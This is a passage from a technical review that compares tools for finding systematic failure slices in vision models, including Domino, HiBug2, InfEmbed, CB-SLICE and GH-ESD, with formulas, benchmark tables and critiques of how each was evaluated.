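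Testing on images from outside the original dataset is still not standard in newer tools. *VISLIX* (2025) presents an interactive system for auditing object detectors but leaves the search for images beyond the validation set to future work. It also warns that the system's automatically generated explanations can be ungrounded, for example when they confuse a partly hidden object with a misclassified one.

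### Why Domino did well in one study and badly in another

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because the studies tested different parts of Domino under different conditions. Johnson and colleagues ignored Domino's phrases and asked people to describe its groups, while Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues judged the phrases. Domino's groups can be useful even when its phrases are not, as the mug arithmetic suggested.

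*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In its tests, existing tools found slices on which the audited model did significantly worse, but their descriptions of those slices did not give a developer enough to act on. When judging a slice by eye, the researchers compared it with a sample of the remaining data to avoid blaming the failures on a feature common to the whole dataset. They too were proposing an alternative, though they suggest that the existing tools could complement it if the descriptions improved.

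The two studies also differed in how many errors Domino could analyse. Johnson and colleagues gave it three quarters of COCO and a model that missed between 17% and 42% of the objects, depending on the type of object. Gao and colleagues gave it about 50 images per class and a classifier, ViT-H/14, that rarely failed. Domino is probably least useful for the most accurate models, unless a developer can collect many more labelled images that those models get wrong.

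Neither study measured how many failures Domino missed. A hypothesis can be correct while a more serious failure goes unnoticed, and several correct hypotheses may describe the same failure. The 73% success rate covers only what people concluded from the slices Domino returned, not failures that never formed a slice.

Johnson and colleagues have published the images that they judged to match each hypothesis. Training a classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate these images from others of the same object would measure how well CLIP represents each property. If the correct hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices often involved properties that CLIP represents poorly, and those from Domino's slices rarely did, that would be good evidence that CLIP's blind spots limit what people learn from Domino. But with only 20 correct hypotheses from PlaneSpot and 32 from Domino in the main analysis, only a large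 difference would be detectable.

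## Comparisons with tools that use attributes or other representations

Several newer tools search through named properties of the images, look inside the audited model, or test hypotheses written in ordinary language, instead of grouping errors by their CLIP embeddings. They avoid CLIP's blind spots only if what they use in place of the CLIP embedding represents the difference that causes the failure.

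The limit on purity from the mug example also applies to tools that use attributes, because its proof does not require z to be an embedding. Suppose z is a list of labels that a language model has given each image. If the labels carry no information about handles among mugs in the same cell of the confusion matrix, no combination of labels can select a slice purer than the purest cell.

### Attributes first, slices second

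*HiBug2* divides most slice discovery methods into two families. "Slice-then-tag" methods, such as Domino, form groups of images and then describe them. "Tag-then-slice" methods label the images, then search the labels for groups with many errors. HiBug2 belongs to the second family, as does AdaVision by this classification. The argument for labelling first is that CLIP's embedding mixes many properties together, so a cluster may not correspond to any property that matters for the task.

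HiBug2 starts by asking a GPT model for attributes, such as a person's pose, and for the tags each attribute can take, such as "sitting". It asks about the main object, the background and the image as a whole. To find attributes that suit the dataset, it shows the model pairs of images and asks how they differ. It also asks what might cause errors, for example what could make two species of bear hard to tell apart. GPT-4V then gives every image one tag for each attribute.

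For pose estimation, the task of locating a person's joints in an image, HiBug2 used 46 attributes, including camera angle, image noise and whether the background has a similar colour to the person. Its predecessor, HiBug, used ten, which mostly described the person's appearance. CLIP learns from captions, which rarely mention image noise, so asking about noise directly may reveal a difference that CLIP's embedding represents weakly.

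The next difficulty is searching the combinations of tags. Even with only two tags per attribute, 46 attributes give about 121,000 combinations of three tags. HiBug2 can shorten the search because adding a tag to a slice never makes it larger. It starts with single tags, drops any slice with fewer than ten images, and builds combinations of more tags only from the slices that remain. It cannot prune by accuracy in the same way, because adding a tag may raise or lower accuracy. At the end, it removes every slice on which the audited model does better than on a broader slice that contains it. For combinations of four tags, this search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

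The search can find causes of failure that a developer would not have thought of. For example, BLIP, an image-text model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a man-made object, such as the iron fence of a zoo. The attribute "is man-made object presented" had seemed irrelevant beforehand.

### More failure slices than images

HiBug2 returns many slices. In a test on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, with 850 images of each, it found 1,086 failure slices for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP used as a classifier and 384 for BLIP. For the smallest of four pose models, it found 11,357 failure slices in 7,057 images.

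Many of these slices overlap, and some are probably due to chance. A slice counts as a failure if the model's accuracy on it is at least 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy, and it may contain as few as ten images. The ResNet-18 classified about 71% of the bears correctly, so a slice of ten images would have about a 13% chance of qualifying even if its combination of tags had no effect on accuracy. The final clean-up does not remove such slices, because a slice that scores low by chance will usually score lower than the broader slices that contain it. A developer would need to test the most interesting slices on new images.

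The comparison with Domino consists of examples. For a photograph of a van, Domino gave descriptions such as "van" and "delivery", while HiBug2 gave tags for the van's colour, visibility and damage, and for background clutter and image sharpness. HiBug2's tags are more informative, but the example does not show which tool finds more failures.

The numerical comparisons are with HiBug and with random selection. The researchers used each method to choose extra training images, retrained the audited model and averaged the results of five runs.

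| Images chosen by | Bears (accuracy) | Poses (average precision) | Cars and pedestrians (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random selection | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 came first in all three tasks, but its lead over HiBug on the bear task was only about two images in a test set of 250. All four practitioners who tried both tools preferred HiBug2. Neither comparison includes a tool that groups errors by their embeddings.

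### What the attribute list leaves out

A tool that searches named attributes cannot return a slice defined by an attribute missing from its list. If neither a person nor the language model lists the side a mug's handle is on, HiBug2 can find a failure related to handle position only through other attributes that happen to be correlated with it.

Longer lists help, but it is difficult to measure what they omit. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a list of 758 things and 437 attributes to search for failures in image generators. The list covered about 90% of the things and attributes named in each of four collections of captions and prompts, two of which had supplied some of the entries. This is broad coverage of what people write about, but it is little evidence that the list covers visible differences people rarely describe, which are the ones CLIP is most likely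 to miss.

An attribute on the list also helps only if the labeller recognises it. GPT-4V did better than guessing on the CLIP-blind pairs but still got most of them wrong. Some of these pairs differed in which way an animal faced. HiBug2 checks that each tag is in the permitted set for its attribute, but a permitted tag can still be wrong. *HiBug2* argues that a few wrong tags will hardly change a slice's average performance. That is reasonable if mistakes are rare and random, but not if the labeller consistently misreads one attribute.

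HiBug2 also has an optional step that uses CLIP to predict failures that the validation images do not contain. It takes a known failure slice and replaces one tag with the tag whose CLIP text embedding is closest. Performance on the predicted slices was lower than overall performance by 7.6% for bears, 34.5% for poses and 64.6% for cars and pedestrians. The step addresses a gap in slice discovery, but CLIP's text encoder determines which replacement tags it tries.

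### Measuring the labeller's mistakes

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* also uses CLIP, but to label images. Experts first write a list of attributes based on an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For driving, the list might include a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and visibility. CLIP compares each image with phrases for each attribute's possible values and assigns the value that matches best. A search algorithm called SliceLine then ranks groups of images that share one attribute value or a pair of them by error rate and size.

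In this arrangement, a blind spot of CLIP shows up as wrong labels, and a person can estimate how often labels are wrong by checking a sample. The researchers use such estimates to correct the error rates. Let a be the audited model's true error rate on images with some property, and b its rate on images without it. Among the images that CLIP labels as having the property, let p be the share that really have it. Among the rest, let q be the share that really lack it. If CLIP's labelling mistakes are unrelated to the audited model's errors, the error rates observed in the two groups are

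u = p·a + (1 − p)·b

v = (1 − q)·a + q·b,

where u is the rate among images labelled as having the property and v the rate among the others. Solving for a gives

a = [q·u − (1 − p)·v] / (p + q − 1).

For example, in the second collection of mugs, the classifier misses 40% of the 500 mugs with the handle on the left and 10% of the other 9,500. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 mugs as left-handled and is right about 300 of them. Then p = 0.3 and q is about 0.978. The observed error rate is only 19% among the labelled mugs, because most of them are mislabelled, and about 10.7% among the rest. Putting these numbers into the formula recovers the true rate of 40%.

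The denominator, p + q − 1, measures how well CLIP detects the property. It equals the share of labelled images that have the property minus the share of unlabelled images that have it. If CLIP's labels carry no information about the property, the two shares are equal and the denominator is zero, so no correction is possible and the tool marks the slice as invalid. This is an advantage over Domino, which gives no sign that its embedding lacks a property. However, the warning covers only properties on the list, and someone has to check a sample of labels for each value (the researchers used 60 images per value).

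A denominator close to zero also magnifies small errors in the estimates. With 60 checked images, an estimate of p = 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.06. An estimate of 0.24 instead would give a corrected error rate of 48%, and an estimate of 0.36 would give 35%.

The assumption that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated can fail too, because a dark or blurred image may be hard for both CLIP and the audited model. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of the left-handled mugs that CLIP labels correctly and 55% of those it labels wrongly. The true rate is still 40%, but the formula gives about 29%. The researchers derive extra terms that would correct this error, but leave them out in practice because estimating them would take too much human work.

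### How well the correction worked

The first test used the table of artificial samples described earlier. Nine two-valued properties give 162 possible slices of one or two properties, and about 30 of these were weak enough to count. When the simulated labels were good, the search found almost exactly the same slices as with perfect labels, with or without the correction. When the labels were poor, the uncorrected search found only a few slices with strong effects. Combining its results with those of the corrected search recovered most of the weak slices but also produced some false alarms. The data exclude correlations by design, so this test does not show what happens when labelling mistakes and model errors coincide.

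A more realistic test used 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The audited model, a vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet, had to recognise that each photograph showed a person. It was right 94.4% of the time, but it often gave a label such as "artifact" when the person wore a hat. Error rates calculated from the dataset's annotations are close to the true rates and can be used for comparison.

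| Group | Error rate from the annotations | Error rate from CLIP's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hats | 69% | 38% | 61% |
| People in hats without a beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Young people in hats | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| People in hats who are not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |

CLIP's labels made all of these failures look milder than they were. CLIP labelled 7,393 photographs as women in hats, but only 2,947 were annotated that way. Across the seven slices that the corrected search ranked highest, the correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and annotated rates from about 16 percentage points to about 10. It overshot in six of the seven, and for people who were not smiling it moved the estimate further from the annotated rate. The ranking was more accurate than the individual estimates, since the seven slices included the six worst according to the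 annotations.

Pale skin was close to a blind spot for CLIP, which labeled it poorly. Without the correction, the top slice was pale-skinned people in hats. The correction marked that slice as invalid, which removed a misleading result but left the audit unable to tell whether the model did worse on people with pale skin.

The researchers also applied Domino, Spotlight and the method of Jain and colleagues to the model. They used the Jaccard coefficient to compare the top slice from each method with the five worst slices according to the annotations. The coefficient is the number of images two groups share divided by the number that appear in either.

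| Tool | Images in the top slice | Error rate on the slice | Overlap with the five worst annotated slices | Share of all misses in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| Method of Jain and colleagues | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

The low overlaps make the older tools look worse than they were. Spotlight's overlap of 0.32 with the worst annotated slice, women in hats, means that about 1,700 images belonged to both. Women in hats made up about 42% of Spotlight's slice, compared with 1.5% of the dataset. Domino's slice contained about as many women in hats, but it was much larger, so they made up only 14% of it. A person would have a fair chance of noticing the hats in Spotlight's slice but a poor chance in Domino's. The method of Jain and colleagues relies on CLIP and still produced a description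 that mentioned hats, which suggests that CLIP represents hats well enough for that purpose.

The benchmark also favours the new tool because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same list of attributes that the tool searches. A slice based on something outside the list would score badly even if it described a real failure. The researchers acknowledge that the other tools could find such failures.

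Three further tests used models that detect pedestrians, but most of the results had no annotations to be checked against. The sampled labels do show that CLIP's accuracy as a labeller is uneven. In two datasets of street scenes, more than 80% of the people it labelled as wearing bright clothes were wearing them, but it found only 30% and 23% of the people who were. For blur, the denominator p + q − 1 was about 0.19 in one dataset, compared with 0.78 for gender. On railway images, where the audited model's main weakness involved age, only 42% of the people CLIP labelled as young were young. One slice of these images had a corrected error rate of exactly 100%, which could easily be too high.

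### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a tool that uses no outside model. It groups test images by which training examples affected the audited model's answers. The paper calls a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and defines that reason by the training data.

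The tool relies on influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. For a training example t and a test image x, the estimate is

I(t, x) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A full explanation of one test image would need a value for every training example. InfEmbed approximates H⁻¹ and compresses each image's gradient to about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two such vectors gives the influence of one image on the other. It then groups the vectors with k-means.

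The method is closely related to tools that search the audited model's activations. If InfEmbed uses only the model's last layer, it tends to place two images together when

(y − ŷ)·(y′ − ŷ′) × (h·h′)

is large. Here y is the true label written as a vector, ŷ is the vector of predicted probabilities, h is the vector of activations before the last layer, and the primes mark the second image. The first factor is large when the model makes the same kind of mistake on both images, and the second when their activations are similar. Correct and confident answers have y − ŷ close to zero, so errors stand out without a weight like Domino's γ.

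InfEmbed therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as these tools. Like them, it may have trouble with rare types of image that the model never learned to separate. InfEmbed can also use gradients from earlier layers, which add information that the last activations no longer contain.

InfEmbed explains a slice by returning its "opponents", the training examples that most increased the loss on it. In one slice of ImageNet errors, the audited model had misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. CLIP would probably place snakes and clocks far apart, so a tool that grouped errors by CLIP embeddings would be unlikely to put them in the same slice.

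Opponents may also reveal a cause that does not appear in the test images. Wang and colleagues trained a model to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. They added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training image from one stage and left the test images unchanged. The model failed on test images from that stage because the mark was missing, much as a classifier that relies on drains fails on patients without one. InfEmbed found the failure with all three marks, and about 80% of the opponents carried the mark. But every training image from that stage had it, so this figure shows that most opponents came from the right stage, not that InfEmbed singled out the mark. A person looking at the opponents would still have a good chance of noticing a tag or a stripe.

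On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher average precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type.

| Data | Tool | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
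| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The large gain on rare slices is surprising because the audited model's activations did badly on them in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments. Influence embeddings may keep information that the activations do not, or k-means may suit them better than Domino's mixture model suits CLIP. The comparison changes both the representation and the algorithm, so it cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues also report better coherence for InfEmbed, but they measure coherence with the quantity that k-means minimises, which favours their tool.

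On SpotCheck's drawn pictures, InfEmbed's discovery rate was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot and 0.64 for Domino. However, 15% of InfEmbed's slices matched no planted failure, about twice PlaneSpot's share. Replacing k-means with either of two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89, so the result does not depend much on k-means. But the researchers used only some of SpotCheck's features, and their figures for Domino, Spotlight and Barlow are the same as those Plumb and colleagues published. If they did not rerun these tools, the rates may come from different sets of pictures.

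InfEmbed needs the model's weights and training data, so it cannot audit a model that a developer can reach only through an online interface. The test data must contain the failure, and a person has to work out what the opponents have in common. If a model fails on a type of image because its training data had no examples of that type, InfEmbed has none to show as an explanation.

### Concepts inside the audited model

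*CB-SLICE* works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It searches the concept predictions for failure slices. *CB-SLICE* argues that Domino's explanations, which come from a separate language or image model, have no direct connection to how the audited model reached its answer.

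CB-SLICE first looks for concepts that matter to the errors. For each misclassified image, it sets a concept to absent and then to present, and observes how the model's answer changes. The score for the concept is

T = (1 − c)·KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c·KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the model's original answer, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are its answers with the concept set to absent and present. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores within each class and keeps the concepts that score highest.

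CB-SLICE fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's confidence in each concept. Two extra terms in the loss favor slices whose images share both true and predicted concepts, so that each slice collects images with the same concept mistakes. To describe a slice, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and reports the ones that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

Any difference that changes the model's answer must pass through the concept layer, so CB-SLICE does not depend on CLIP's embedding to detect it. However, CB-SLICE can describe the failure only in terms of the model's list of concepts. For example, a concept bottleneck model for collapsed lungs might have learned to predict the concept "visible lung edge" from chest drains. For untreated patients, CB-SLICE could report that the model fails to detect the lung edge. That would be true and useful, but it would not mention drains unless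 "chest drain" were also a concept. If another model supplies the concept labels for training, the bottleneck model can also inherit that model's blind spots.

CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so a developer still has to check whether a reported concept is just as common among the images the model gets right. It also ranks slices partly by how compact they are in the concept space, so the ranking cannot correct for a concept missing from that space.

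*CB-SLICE* reports that its tool recovered well-known biases better than earlier tools on several benchmarks, and that restricting the search to error-prone concepts substantially improved its performance. Testing on well-known biases favours the tool, because a designer can include those biases among the concepts it searches.

### Hypotheses about single objects

Most of the tools discussed so far describe an image by a list of separate properties. GH-ESD, from a team at Apple, targets object detection and segmentation, where a failure may involve an object and its surroundings, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a car. Zhang et al. argue that a list of tags captures such relations poorly, because the tags "bicycle" and "car" can both apply to an image in which neither object hides the other.

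GH-ESD collects hypotheses in two ways. A language model reads a description of the task and suggests likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and a language model turns recurring patterns in these descriptions into further hypotheses. For every object or error, a vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL then receives the image, the location and one hypothesis, and answers yes or no. GH-ESD converts the model's raw scores for the two words into a number between 0 and 1:

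s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The trend test uses the objects with s above 0.5. GH-ESD sorts them by score, slides a window along the list and fits a straight line in each window to see whether errors rise with the score. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. This rule can be lenient in small windows. If five objects have scores that rise in steps of 0.02 and the model is wrong only about the highest-scoring one, the slope is 10, fifty times the threshold, although one error is hardly evidence of a pattern. Zhang et al. report that results were stable over a broad range of settings, and they offer a stricter alternative based on rank correlation and a significance test.

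To evaluate GH-ESD, the team built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images: everyday photographs from COCO, street scenes from KITTI, and a set of faces. They gathered the errors of four object detectors and one segmentation model. Three researchers defined 21 slices each for detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, versus 0.63 for the baseline tools.

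The benchmark's failures are more realistic than planted ones, but its data is cleaner than a real audit's. The team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the defined slices. A tool therefore never has to separate a defined slice from unrelated errors, which kept purity low in the mug example.

The comparison is also a weak test of embeddings. To run FACTS, which clusters whole images in CLIP space, the team marked an image as wrong if any object in it was wrong. A street scene with twenty correctly detected people and one missed bicycle therefore counts as an error, and its embedding represents the whole scene. A tool that embedded each object separately might have done better. HiBug2 and HiBug are fairer comparisons because they can label individual objects, although they also aggregate errors by image.

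GH-ESD could in principle test the hypothesis that a detector fails on mugs with the handle on the left, but a language model would have to propose it or a person would have to add it by hand. The vision-language model has an advantage over CLIP's single vector because it can process the marked region together with a specific question. It would still have to tell left from right for the hypothesis to pass the trend test.

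### Who ran the comparisons

The developers of each new tool ran the comparisons that favour it, and their choices affect the results. For rare slices in photographs, Wang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.40 for Domino. Yu and colleagues, who were testing a different rival on the public part of the benchmark, got 0.53, although they measured lower scores than Wang and colleagues for the other two slice types. With the higher figure, InfEmbed's lead over Domino on rare slices would fall from 25 points to about 12.

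HiBug2 has had something closer to an outside test, since Zhang et al. ran it as a baseline for their own method, GH-ESD. They replaced HiBug2's original language model with the newer GPT-5.2 to avoid underestimating it, and GH-ESD still did better. But they had also designed the benchmark, which was built around relations between objects. For the noise correction, InfEmbed and CB-SLICE, the favourable results described here come only from the researchers who developed them.
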